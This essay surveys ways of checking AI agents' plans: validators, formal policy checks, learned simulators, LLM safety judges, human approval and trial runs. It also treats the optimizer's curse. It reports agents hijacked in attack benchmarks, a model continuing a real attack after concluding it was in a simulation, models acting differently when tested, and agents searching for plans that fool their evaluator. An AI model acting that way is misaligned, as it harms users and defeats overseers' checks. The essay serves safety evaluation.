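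Researchers became more interested in pairing language models with validators partly because the models planned badly. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reports that on average only about 12 per cent of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. Claude 3 Opus, given no worked example, solved 356 of 600 block-stacking puzzles. It solved none when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, a change that does not affect a conventional planning program.

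GPT-4 was also a poor judge of its own work. In a test on graph colouring, a puzzle in which linked points must have different colours, it was no better at recognising correct solutions than at finding them. Having it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it rejected correct colourings and ended up with wrong ones.

Kambhampati and colleagues propose a loop in which a language model suggests plans and external critics, such as VAL, test them. If a plan fails, the criticism goes back to the language model, which tries again. Any plan that passes is sound relative to the critics' models, however unreliable the language model is. The loop may still find no plan if the language model never suggests a good one. Language models can also help write the descriptions that the critics use, but Kambhampati and colleagues want people to verify and refine those descriptions.

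The figures for planning are now old, and *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) makes the opposite claim in its title. A model that plans better will have more of its plans accepted, but acceptance still means only that the plan works in the situation described. If a language model also translates the principal's request into PDDL, the translation errors that Dantas and colleagues found occur before the validator runs.

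### Formal policy checks

A validator needs a description of what every action does. A formal policy check can work with less information, because it only has to prove that a system never breaks a particular rule, such as "never delete a database without a person's approval".

*Agentproof* (2026) does this for workflow graphs, which are maps of the steps and branches an agent can take. Many agent frameworks already contain such a graph, and the Agentproof tool can extract it from four of them. The tool then looks for structural faults, such as dead ends, and tests rules about the order of steps. Of 18 workflows tested, 5 had structural faults and 10 had no point at which a person had to approve an action. The researchers picked these workflows, so the figures don't show how common such faults are in general. The check takes less than a second, even for graphs with 5,000 steps.

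For the clinic, such a tool could prove that every path to the deletion compares record counts first, including paths that no rehearsal took. It could not show that comparing counts was a good test, or that the person at an approval step would read the plan before clicking "approve".

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, prove something about a guard program instead of the agent's workflow. A user states a rule in ordinary language, for example that the agent may not send email outside the company. A language model then writes a short program that decides whether to allow an action, along with a precondition and postcondition for that program. Ambiguities go back to the user as questions, and automatically generated tests catch simple mistakes. Finally, a conventional verifier tries to prove the statement

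{C_pre} p {C_post},

which means that if the precondition holds when the guard program p starts, p will finish with the postcondition true. If the proof fails, the verifier returns an error or a counterexample, and the language model revises the program.

The proof covers the guard program but not the conditions it is proved to meet or the inputs it receives. A language model wrote the conditions, and Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to check that the conditions express the intended rule. While the agent is working, a language model also reads each proposed action and fills in the program's inputs. If it overlooks one outside address in a list of recipients, the program will correctly apply its rule to an incomplete list and let the email through.

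Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents in ten different settings. Against an undefended agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 51.9 per cent of attacks succeeded on average. None succeeded with VeriGuard, or when the researchers instead asked a language model whether each action complied with the policy. However, the agent completed 63.3 per cent of its tasks with VeriGuard, compared with 40.2 per cent with the language-model check.

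The benchmark doesn't show how much the proof contributes to security. When the researchers added VeriGuard's stages one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added formal verification. The proof may still help against attacks the benchmark doesn't include.

The results also depend on how the system responds to a violation it catches. Halting the whole task stopped every attack, but the agent then completed no tasks. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and asking for a new plan preserved most of its useful work but let 11.9 per cent of attacks through. Blocking the offending tool call and also asking for a new plan gave the best results.

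Like a validator, a policy check tests whether a plan is correct in the model, but it usually covers only part of the specification. Most policies are prohibitions, so an agent that does nothing complies with them. An agent can also obey every rule about single actions and still do harm over a whole task. Dantas and colleagues conclude that no existing system gives formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks.

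### Simulation in a learned world model

Validators and policy checks both rely on rules that somebody has written down. Kambhampati and colleagues remark that a simulator can take the place of a verifier, but that somebody then has to write the simulator. A learned world model avoids much of this work. Developers train a model on records of past actions and their results, and then use it to predict what a new plan would do. Given a starting situation s₀ and actions a₁, a₂, …, it predicts

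ŝ₁ = f(s₀, a₁), ŝ₂ = f(ŝ₁, a₂), and so on.

Each prediction becomes the input for the next, so early mistakes carry forward. Suppose the model predicts each step correctly 98 per cent of the time, its errors are independent, and it never recovers from one. For a plan of 20 steps, the chance of predicting every step correctly is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. Rerunning the simulation helps only if the errors are random. If the model has never encountered a reminder service, every run will leave it out.

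This kind of check could reveal a service missing from the manager's list. A model trained on the records of many clinics might have learned that most of them send reminders, and might predict that deleting an appointment database stops the messages. But the same model might predict this failure at a clinic that telephones its patients instead, because its predictions are based on what usually happens. The manager needs to know what is connected to this clinic's database.

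Language models can already simulate an agent's environment. To get thousands of examples of agents behaving safely and unsafely, *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) had a language model invent the replies of most of the agents' tools. It used these examples to train a safety checker, not to approve real plans. The checker later agreed with human labels on 82 of 100 real execution records. This suggests that the simulated episodes were similar enough to real ones to be useful for training, but it doesn't show that a simulator can predict what a particular command will do at a particular company. Asked to simulate the deletion at the clinic, a language model could easily reply "database deleted successfully", which is true, without mentioning the effect on patients.

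A successful simulation in a learned model is evidence that the plan would work in situations like those in the model's training data. This evidence is weakest for unusual plans, and an agent that searches for the plan with the best simulated result may find one that exploits the model's errors. Comparing predictions with observations while the plan runs can reveal some of these errors, but only after the agent has started to act.

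### Judgment by a language model

A simpler method is to show a language model the proposed action and ask whether it is safe. The model needs no formal specification and can use the request and the conversation so far, so it may notice that a plan does not fit the principal's intention even if the plan breaks no written rule. But its approval means only that it found nothing wrong, so an evaluator needs to know how often such models make mistakes.

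Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, tested their own company's product on 400 situations in which an agent might use a tool, from moving money to managing computer systems. Three people agreed on which actions were safe. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each acted as the agent in all 400 situations under four conditions, which gave 1,600 runs per condition.

| Condition | Unsafe actions carried out | p-value against no check |
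|---|---|---|
| No check | 10.6% | – |
| Check of the agent's text only | 8.1% | 0.060 |
| Check of each tool call before it runs | 7.7% | 0.027 |
| Check of each tool call, with a chance to revise the plan | 7.1% | 0.007 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the check made no difference. At the usual threshold of 0.05, checking tool calls significantly reduced unsafe actions, while checking only the text narrowly missed significance. Neither the difference between checking text and checking tool calls (p = 0.744) nor the further gain from letting the agent revise its plan (p = 0.614) was significant. The results support checking tool calls rather than having no check, but they don't show that this works better than checking the text.

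The check before tool calls, used alone, reduced unsafe actions from 10.6 to 7.7 per cent, or by about 27 per cent. The abstract gives the reduction as 33 per cent, but that figure is for the check combined with revision.

The comparisons probably rest on about 1,000 runs per condition instead of 1,600. Claude's unsafe rate with the text check was 2.4 per cent, which 400 runs could not produce, since 9 unsafe runs would give 2.25 per cent and 10 would give 2.5. Six out of 250 gives exactly 2.4 per cent, and the other rates for individual models also fit a total of 250.

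Results varied widely around these averages, both between models and between types of task. Claude did much better with the text check than with the tool-call check (2.4 against 6.8 per cent unsafe), because when it refused in words it usually didn't act. GPT-5.3 carried out unsafe actions in 16.8 per cent of unchecked runs, twice as often as GPT-5.2, even though its written answers had scored better for responsible behaviour. In system administration, where mistakes are often hard to undo, the unsafe rate was 21.5 per cent with no check and still 16.5 per cent with the full procedure.

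Verma and colleagues report that the check had a false-alarm rate of around 2 per cent and barely changed the share of tasks completed. They give that share as about 70 per cent in the text but 34 to 38 per cent in a chart caption, so their finding that it barely changed is better supported than either figure for the share itself.

Zheng and colleagues trained a small model, StepGuard, specifically to check an agent's actions before they run. It receives the user's request, the available tools, everything the agent has done so far and the next proposed action. Its training examples include pairs of episodes that are identical up to a risky moment, after which the agent acts safely in one and unsafely in the other, so the model has to learn from the action itself rather than the context. Other examples show legitimate uses of the same tools, so that it doesn't learn to reject every payment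 or deletion.

A checker can fail by blocking safe actions or by allowing unsafe ones, and an overall accuracy figure may not show which. In their tests of other checkers, Zheng and colleagues found that AgentDoG recognised 98.8 per cent of unsafe actions but only 26.5 per cent of safe ones, so it would have blocked most ordinary work. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, recognised 98.9 per cent of safe actions but only 22.2 per cent of unsafe ones. StepGuard was more balanced, correctly classifying 78.4 per cent of safe cases and 86.4 per cent of unsafe ones across its benchmarks.

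Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 proposed actions are unsafe. A checker with StepGuard's error rates would let through about 7 of the 50 and block about 205 of the 950 safe ones. Just under 1 per cent of the actions it approved would be unsafe, compared with 5 per cent of all proposed actions. Most of the actions it blocked would be safe. Benchmarks contain many deliberately difficult cases, though, so the checker may raise fewer false alarms in everyday use.

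Zheng and colleagues tested how much StepGuard helps in practice by attaching it to an agent and running three benchmarks. AgentDojo and AgentDyn test whether attackers can hijack an agent, and AgentHarm tests whether the agent will carry out harmful requests.

| Benchmark | Successful attacks or harm score, without → with StepGuard | Legitimate tasks completed, without → with StepGuard |
|---|---|---|
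| AgentDojo | 25.1% → 1.2% | 89.7% → 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | 21.2% → 9.3% | 73.3% → 66.7% |
| AgentHarm | 22.8 → 3.4 | 70.9% → 52.8% |

The results on AgentDojo are impressive, but on AgentHarm the agent lost about a quarter of its legitimate work. Zheng and colleagues say none of the methods they tried achieved a clearly good balance there.

The comparison with other checkers is closer. StepGuard's average accuracy in judging single steps was 84.8 per cent, against 84.0 for TS-Guard, an earlier checker of the same type, and 81.3 for GPT-5.4. Zheng and colleagues repeated these tests three times and found that StepGuard's scores varied by less than 0.6 points. But each repeat used the same trained model, so this shows only that the measurement is stable, not that StepGuard would still beat TS-Guard if both were retrained.

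StepGuard did worse than some ordinary filters for harmful text on one set of openly harmful requests. Its accuracy on that set rose by 8.3 points after the researchers added 1,000 examples of harmful intent to its training. A language model's approval therefore depends heavily on whether the model's training covered the relevant problem, and a principal who reads the approval can't easily tell whether it did.

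### Human approval

A person's approval both gives permission and expresses a belief that the plan is good, and the two are easily confused. If the clinic's manager has the authority to approve a deletion, the manager's approval is enough to permit the agent to go ahead, but it doesn't establish whether the plan will work. People are well placed to judge whether a plan fits their own intentions, and one might expect them to recognise which plans would help them.

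Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested this expectation in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, using an interface called Planorama. They gave 126 people a total of 300 multi-step questions in mathematics and trivia, with two plans for each question, both written by language models. Participants first said which plan they thought would be more helpful, then tried to answer the question by following one of the two, chosen at random. This produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan.

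The random assignment lets the researchers separate people's preferences from their results, but a skilled participant may succeed even with a bad plan. Balepur and colleagues corrected for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In simplified form, the probability that a participant answers correctly is

P(correct) = σ(γ(θ − β)),

where θ is the participant's skill, β is the difficulty of the question when using that plan, γ is how sharply the result depends on skill, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For correct answers, they also modelled how long the participant took. The more helpful plan is the one that makes the same question easier, and so has the lower β.

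The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52.0 per cent of the mathematics questions and 55.7 per cent of the trivia questions, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. If the questions were split evenly between the two subjects, chance alone would often produce differences of this size. Individual participants were also about as fast and accurate with the plan they had preferred as with the one they had rejected.

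Other judges did little better. GPT-4o preferred the more helpful plan for 58.7 per cent of the mathematics questions and 56.3 per cent of the trivia questions. A GPT-4o agent also carried out the plans to simulate a participant. The plan that worked better for the agent also worked better for people in 57.3 per cent of the mathematics cases and 62.7 per cent of the trivia cases.

People tended to prefer shorter plans and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. These features mostly failed to predict whether a plan would help, although shorter plans did help with trivia. Some problems became visible only when somebody tried the plan. For example, participants had to name the country where the sport played by the Auckland Aces originated. People preferred a plan with a single search, but that search led one participant to an irrelevant page. Everyone who followed the alternative,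 which used two smaller searches, got the answer right.

A plan can be unhelpful even when its steps are sound. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts that used the least helpful plans and found that most failed because the person or model following the plan carried out a valid step badly. An evaluator who checks such a plan for errors may find none, because the problem is that the steps are poorly suited to whoever has to follow them.

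These results apply only indirectly to approving an agent's plans. The participants chose between two plausible plans and then did the work themselves, whereas the clinic's manager had to accept or reject one plan that an agent would carry out. Spotting an obviously dangerous command is probably easier than guessing which of two sensible plans is slightly better. Still, the study gives a good reason not to treat a person's preference for a plan as evidence that it will work. Managers can also supply information missing from the plan, so asking them "What else uses this database?" may be more useful than asking them to rate the plan.

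### Trial runs of the whole agent

All these checks predict or judge what would happen, whereas in a trial run the agent carries out its tasks in a test environment, where mistakes should do no damage. A trial can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for, such as a search tool that returns the wrong page. It can also show how the agent responds to surprises, which reading a fixed plan cannot do.

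A series of harmless trials lets an evaluator estimate an upper limit on how often the agent will do harm. Suppose an agent completes 300 independent trials without causing harm. If its true rate of harm were 1 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The evaluator can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent, provided that real tasks resemble the trials and the agent behaves the same way in both.

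The agent may behave differently in a test than in real use, because language models can notice signs that they are being tested. In one of the incidents that Anthropic reported, Claude Mythos 5 carried on with a real attack after wrongly concluding that it was in a simulation. The incident shows that models' behaviour can depend on whether they think the consequences are real, though not how often they reason this way.

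This can distort trials in either direction. A model may be more careful when it thinks people are assessing it, and so look safer than it is. Or it may take risks because it thinks nothing is at stake, as Mythos 5 apparently did, and look more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use.

Trials provide weaker evidence of safety if the agent behaves well only because it recognises them as tests. Suppose it did so in 270 of 300 trials. The remaining 30 would be the only evidence of how it behaves when it believes the task is real. If none of those 30 showed harm, they would rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only rates of harm above about 9.5 per cent. Thousands more trials that the agent recognised by the same signs would not improve this figure. Evaluators can remove the signs they know about and search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the model may not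 write down everything that influences its choices.

An agent's behaviour can also change between the trial and real use without retraining. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on three benchmarks, with and without "skills", which are reusable written instructions for ordinary tasks such as uploading files. The skills raised success on legitimate tasks by 10.3 percentage points on average, and raised the share of harmful requests on which the agent took an unsafe action by the same amount. In one example, an agent without skills refused to microwave a mobile phone. With skills, it recognised the danger but still put the phone in and switched the microwave on.

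Zhang and colleagues then compared individual runs and found that, of 151 that were safe without skills, 50 became unsafe when the agent received the same request with skills. In 24 of those 50, the agent took an unsafe action but failed to achieve the harmful goal, so a trial that recorded only completed harm would have missed them. The underlying models, tools and permissions were the same with and without skills. An agent's safe record is therefore weak evidence that it will remain safe after somebody adds new instructions.

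A guard that checked each tool call before it ran reduced the rate of unsafe actions by 23.8 to 46.2 percentage points across the three benchmarks, and the agents kept some of their gains on legitimate tasks. The effect was much larger than RAIL Guard's, but the agents in this study faced harmful requests and took unsafe actions far more often to begin with. The result suggests that testing an agent in advance works best alongside checks on the actions it proposes during use.

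The following table sets out the claim that each check can support, along with the assumption that most needs testing by some other means.

| Check | Claim established | Main untested assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Plan validator | Every step can run and the plan reaches its goal in the described situation | The description includes everything that affects the result |
| Formal policy check | The workflow or guard program never breaks the stated rule | The rule expresses what the principal wants, and the program receives accurate inputs |
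| Simulation in a learned world model | The plan is likely to work in situations like those in the training data | This situation is like them in the ways that matter |
| Judgment by a language model | A model with a measured error rate found no problem | The error rate also holds for this kind of plan |
| Human approval | The principal permits the plan and believes that it is good | The principal can tell from reading the plan what it will do |
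| Trial runs | The agent seldom caused harm in the test environment | The agent and its surroundings will be the same in real use |

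## How choosing the best-rated plan weakens its rating

An agent can easily write many plans, so the clinic's manager could ask for a hundred, have an evaluator score each one, and carry out the plan with the highest score. This is usually better than taking the first plan that passes. But the winning plan's score will be too high on average, even if the evaluator doesn't generally overrate plans.

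*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several alternatives and rank them by those estimates. *Optimizer's curse*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the paper's simplest example. Three alternatives are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates each with an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. An analyst who picks that alternative and believes its estimate will therefore get 0.85 less than expected, on average.

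### Why the winner disappoints

Let V(i) be the true value of plan i and e(i) the error in its rating, so that the rating is R(i) = V(i) + e(i). Assume that the errors average zero for every plan. Call the plan with the highest rating w and the plan with the highest true value b. Then:

- R(w) is at least R(b), because w has the highest rating.
- R(b) averages V(b), because the errors average zero.
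- V(b) is at least V(w), because b has the highest true value.

So the winner's rating is on average at least V(b), which is at least what the winner is worth. The average rating and the average worth are equal only if the errors never change which plan wins. If one plan is far better than the rest, the errors rarely change the winner. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected some figures because of a simulation mistake, but still found that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

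Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, split the disappointment into two parts:

R(w) − V(w) = [R(w) − V(b)] + [V(b) − V(w)].

Suppose the top-rated plan has a rating of 9 but is worth 6, and the best available plan is worth 7. The disappointment is 3 points. One point is regret, the value lost by not choosing the best plan. The other two are only a false expectation, but they can still do harm if the manager uses the rating to decide whether a plan is worth its cost.

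### Ten plans or a hundred

For example, suppose each of ten plans is rated at its true value plus an error, and the true values and errors are all independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The ratings then have variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the highest of the ten ratings averages 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.18. Because true value and error have the same distribution and count equally toward the rating, each contributes half of the highest rating on average. The true value of the best-rated plan therefore averages about 1.09.

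| Number of plans | Average rating of the winner | Average true value of the winner | Average true value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Considering more plans still helps in this case, because the best-rated of a hundred plans is better than the best-rated of ten. The manager has no reason to ask for fewer plans, but does have reason to expect the winner to be worse than its rating.

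### Halving the rating

Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian correction, which combines the rating with what the evaluator knew about such plans beforehand. If a plan with true value v has a rating of r, its error must be r − v. With the distributions above, the probability density of that combination is proportional to

exp(−½[v² + (r − v)²]).

The part in square brackets equals 2(v − r/2)² + r²/2, and only the first term depends on v. Given the rating, the true value is therefore normally distributed with mean r/2 and variance 1/2. Halving the rating corrects it, which turns 2.18 into 1.09 and 3.55 into 1.77.

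This is consistent with the assumption that the ratings are unbiased, which means that plans worth 3 get an average rating of 3. Plans *rated* 3 are worth only 1.5 on average because middling plans are much more common than excellent ones, and some of them are overrated by chance. The same correction still applies to the plan that is chosen. The ratings determine which plan wins, so an evaluator that already has all the ratings learns nothing more about a plan's value from the fact that it won.

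More generally, if the true values have mean m and variance τ², and the errors have variance σ², the corrected rating is

m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (r − m).

The correction can change which plan ranks first when the evaluator rates familiar plans more accurately than unfamiliar ones. Suppose an unfamiliar plan has a rating of 3 with an error variance of 1, and a familiar one has a rating of 2 with an error variance of 0.25. With m = 0 and τ² = 1, the corrected ratings are 1.5 for the unfamiliar plan and 1.6 for the familiar one, so the manager should choose the familiar plan despite its lower original rating.

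This correction requires the right values of m, τ² and σ². If the error variance σ² is actually 4, the best-rated of ten plans has an average rating of 3.44 and is worth 0.69 on average, but halving the rating gives 1.72. If the variances are right but the average plan is worth −1 instead of 0, the best-rated plan is worth 0.09 on average, but halving its rating gives 0.59. An evaluator seldom knows these values before seeing any results. In the Planorama experiment, people picked the more helpful of two plans barely more often than chance, which suggests that σ² can be large compared with τ².

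Another remedy is to have a second evaluator rate only the winning plan. If the second evaluator's errors are independent of the first's, the new rating will average 1.09 for the best of ten, and nobody needs to know any variances. But the clinic's two reviewers relied on the same list of services, so both overrated every plan that deleted the old database but had no such bias towards plans that kept a copy. Choosing the best-rated plan would therefore have favoured deletion, and the second review would have confirmed the choice.

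### When a few errors are enormous

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution, but in a heavy-tailed one they are rare without being negligible. Overlooking the reminder service was this kind of large error, since the evaluator could have judged everything else about the plan accurately and still been badly wrong about its value.

Suppose 99 per cent of ratings have errors with a standard deviation of 1, as before, but the other 1 per cent have errors with a standard deviation of 10. (This mixture still has normal tails, but it behaves like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that matters here.) We can calculate the probability that each rating contains one of the large errors, and use it to calculate the plan's expected value.

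| Rating | Expected value if all errors are ordinary | Expected value if 1 in 100 is large |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.53 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 0.08 |

Above a rating of about 4, a higher rating now suggests a worse plan. A plan rated 8 is almost certainly an ordinary plan with a huge error in its rating, because a plan that good would be much rarer than an error that large.

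Considering more plans can then make the result worse. The top-rated plan is worth about 1.0 on average with ten candidates and about 1.3 with a hundred, but only about 0.2 with a thousand, because a plan with one of the ten or so large errors usually gets the top rating. An evaluator who knew the distribution could avoid this by choosing a plan rated about 4 instead of the top-rated one. But the distribution is hard to learn from experience, since a hundred past ratings have a 37 per cent chance of containing no large error.

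How reliable the top rating is depends on whether the rating errors or the plans' true values have heavier tails. If the errors follow a power law and the true values are normally distributed, the top-rated plan becomes no better than an average one as the number of candidates grows. If the true values have heavier tails, a plan with an extremely high rating is usually extremely good, and its rating needs little correction.

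### Illusory gains in refugee matching

In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) looked for the optimizer's curse, also called the winner's curse, in published research. They studied decision rules, such as rules for setting prices or choosing treatments, which are like branching plans applied to many cases. Researchers typically fit a statistical model to past data, use it to find the best rule, and then, before anybody uses the rule, use a model again to estimate how much it would improve results.

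Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers of this sort published in the journal *Management Science* between 2015 and 2024. Of these, 53 used a model to estimate the gain, and 35 used exactly the same model to choose the rule and to evaluate it. The most common justification, given in 25 papers, was that the model made accurate predictions.

One of their mathematical examples shows that accuracy is not enough. It can be illustrated with an invented machine whose output rises steadily with speed, reaches 100 units at 99 per cent of full speed, and then drops to zero at full speed. An engineer fits a straight line through the origin to an unlimited amount of data from all speeds. The line fits well, with a typical error of about 6 units, but it predicts that full speed is best, with an output of 99.5 units, when the actual output there is zero. The line is badly wrong only near full speed, which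 is where the engineer chooses to run the machine. Fitting a second line to separate data would not reveal the problem, because it would be the same line.

They then simulated the problem that resettlement agencies in the United States face in deciding where to place refugees. In 2018, Kirk Bansak and others had proposed an algorithm that would choose the places where a model predicted the best chances of employment. In the simulation, a refugee's chance of a job depended on the person and on the place, but not on how well the two suited each other, so with every place filled to capacity, no reassignment could raise the overall employment rate.

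Bastani and colleagues trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to assign another 1,000 among 43 places. When they followed the 2018 method, the model predicted a gain in employment of around 60 per cent, but the true gain was zero. Two published studies of refugee matching had reported gains of between 22 and 75 per cent, so an illusion alone could produce figures of that size. Two other types of model gave smaller illusory gains, though Bastani and colleagues warn that the ranking of the models changes with the details of the simulation.

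One can also estimate the gain using the real outcomes of only those refugees whom the agency happened to send where the algorithm would have, giving more weight to those whose placement was unlikely. This avoids the bias if the original placements were random with known probabilities, but with 43 places there are few matches, so the estimate is very imprecise.

Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) did this with the real data in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. For the original 2018 assignments, the model had predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points over an actual employment rate of 33.7 per cent. The estimate from outcomes was 14.2 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.4 to 28.8. With newer data and a different model, the prediction was 8.4 points and the estimate from outcomes was 4.3, with an interval from −7.0 to 15.7. Several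 other versions of the analysis gave intervals entirely above zero. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not produce their original results. They suggest that their models pulled extreme predictions towards the average, much as the Bayesian correction does.

The two papers are compatible. Bastani and colleagues state that their simulation shows the usual evaluation would show large gains whether or not the matching algorithms work, but does not prove the algorithms ineffective. The real outcomes are reassuring about refugee matching, but the intervals are wide enough to also include a gain half as large as the model predicted.

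### Agents that search for high ratings

So far the errors have favoured the winning plan only by luck, but an agent can also look for plans that the evaluator will rate highly. Even an agent that just keeps submitting new plans until one passes can get a bad plan approved. If an evaluator wrongly approves 2 per cent of bad plans and its errors are independent, 50 bad plans have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one approval. An agent that understands how the evaluator works needs fewer attempts.

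Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), argued in 2022 that nobody should build an agent whose aim is to get high ratings for its plans. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent's only aim is to find the plan that the evaluator would rate highest.
2. It can search an enormous range of plans.
3. Any evaluator that people can realistically build will badly overrate some of those plans.
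4. A capable agent will find such plans, and they will get higher ratings than any honest plan.
5. Therefore the agent will choose a plan that fools the evaluator over one that achieves the goal.

The opening premise limits the argument to agents that pursue high ratings. Somebody who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun is using ratings, but their goal is not to get a high rating. Turner also does not object here to training an agent with ratings, as long as the trained agent does not end up pursuing the ratings themselves.

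Turner illustrates the difference with two imaginary children. One wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be working hard, and the other wants to work hard. They behave alike at first. But as the first child grows cleverer, he learns what else sways his mother's judgment, and eventually finds something that impresses her more than any amount of homework. According to Turner's *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, preventing this would require the highest-rated plan the child can imagine to involve working hard. Turner thinks this requirement is extreme even for simple goals, such as planting flowers, because the weakness is in the evaluator.

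Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that the danger is real but questioned whether Turner's alternative avoids it. A child trained to value hard work might end up valuing something close to it, such as challenges, and enrol in harder and harder courses while his marks get worse. Shah argued that any capable agent's plans are strongly selected for something, and that a slightly wrong target causes trouble whether it is an evaluator's rating or a goal inside the agent.

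Shah also challenged the premise about evaluators, arguing that an evaluator need only be good enough that this particular agent cannot exploit its mistakes. The evaluator could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself, and reject any plan that would make the agent much smarter without also improving the evaluator.

Turner replied that inexact values can still be useful. One student may care slightly more about marks and another about learning, and both will probably do well at school. An agent that wants diamonds may overrate a plan for making them, but it has a reason to avoid such mistakes because they lead to fewer diamonds, whereas an agent that wants high ratings has a reason to seek out plans that its evaluator overrates. Turner doubted that a cleverer evaluator would solve this, since checking a plan is no longer easier than writing one when the writer is trying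 to defeat the check.

Another commenter objected that the agent itself would decide what counts as a mistake. A plan that its programmer considers a trick could look to the agent like a clever way to get what it values. This is a serious problem for Turner's reply, which shows that an agent would try to protect its own goal, but not that this goal is the one people wanted.

Turner and Shah disagree partly because they compare the two designs under different conditions. Turner compares them when each works as intended, and an agent that successfully pursues ratings still isn't pursuing diamonds. Shah compares them when people have made realistic mistakes in building each one, in which case it is unclear which does worse. Turner seems right that pursuing ratings adds a problem, but that does not show that the remaining problems are smaller in his design. Neither offered experiments that would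 settle this.

Both sides of the dispute accept that a rating becomes weaker evidence the harder an agent has searched for a plan that would earn it, and for somebody checking plans, this matters more than the dispute. If the clinic's agent wrote one plan and the evaluator approved it, the manager can trust that approval more than if the agent had rewritten the plan forty times to satisfy the same evaluator. An evaluator who knows only the final plan can't tell these cases apart, so the number of rejected versions is worth recording.

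### Correcting ratings from observed results

Suppose the clinic's manager has used the same agent and evaluator for fifty earlier jobs, choosing the best-rated of ten plans each time and recording each result on the same scale as the ratings. In the normal case above, the average rating would be about 2.18 and the average result about 1.09. The gap between rating and result has a standard deviation of about 0.8 across jobs, so fifty jobs would be enough to estimate the average gap to within about 0.2. The manager would learn that winning plans were rated too high, without needing to know any variances in advance.

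The simplest correction is to subtract the average gap from the next rating. This works as long as the manager keeps choosing from ten plans. But if the agent starts producing a hundred, the winner's rating averages 3.55, and subtracting 1.09 gives 2.46 for a plan worth 1.77. A better correction is to fit a line that predicts results from ratings. In this example the line has a slope of one half, which is the Bayesian correction, and the slope stays the same however many plans the manager considers. With only fifty results, though, the slope is harder to estimate than the average gap.

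Only plans that are carried out produce results, so the manager learns little about the plans the evaluator rated poorly. The manager could learn more by sometimes choosing at random among acceptable plans that are easy to undo. Estimates like those for refugee matching rely on this kind of randomness.

A correction learned in this way also assumes that future errors will resemble the recorded ones. With the rare large errors described above, there is a 61 per cent chance that fifty randomly chosen ratings would include none, and the fitted line would then greatly overestimate a plan rated 8. An agent that has learned to exploit the evaluator will also produce larger gaps than those in the old record. If new results fall short of the *corrected* ratings, the manager has reason to suspect one of these problems, provided the agent has not interfered with how the results are measured.

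## Approving an agent whose plans cannot be fully worked out

Anyone who played chess against Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could be confident of losing even though they couldn't predict its next move. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose editor told him that nobody could write a story about a superhumanly intelligent character.

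A chess player knows the rules perfectly but can't work through every possible game, because there are about 10¹²⁰ of them by Claude Shannon's 1950 estimate. Plans with branches have a milder form of the same problem. A plan with 40 yes-or-no branch points can unfold in 2⁴⁰ ways, or about a trillion. A program that examined a thousand of them every second would need about 35 years to finish. An evaluator who has to stop earlier can only approve the plan provisionally, even if the world model is complete.

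### Expecting a win without predicting the moves

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains that anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers therefore lost the ability to predict all its moves when they made it a better player than themselves. They still knew that it would choose moves that led towards a win, because they had written the rule it used to choose them.

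Suppose a player gives a probability to each move Deep Blue might make next, and somebody builds a second program, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The player has the same expectations about both programs' next moves, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. This is because a surprising move from Deep Blue is probably stronger than the player realizes, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably just a bad move.

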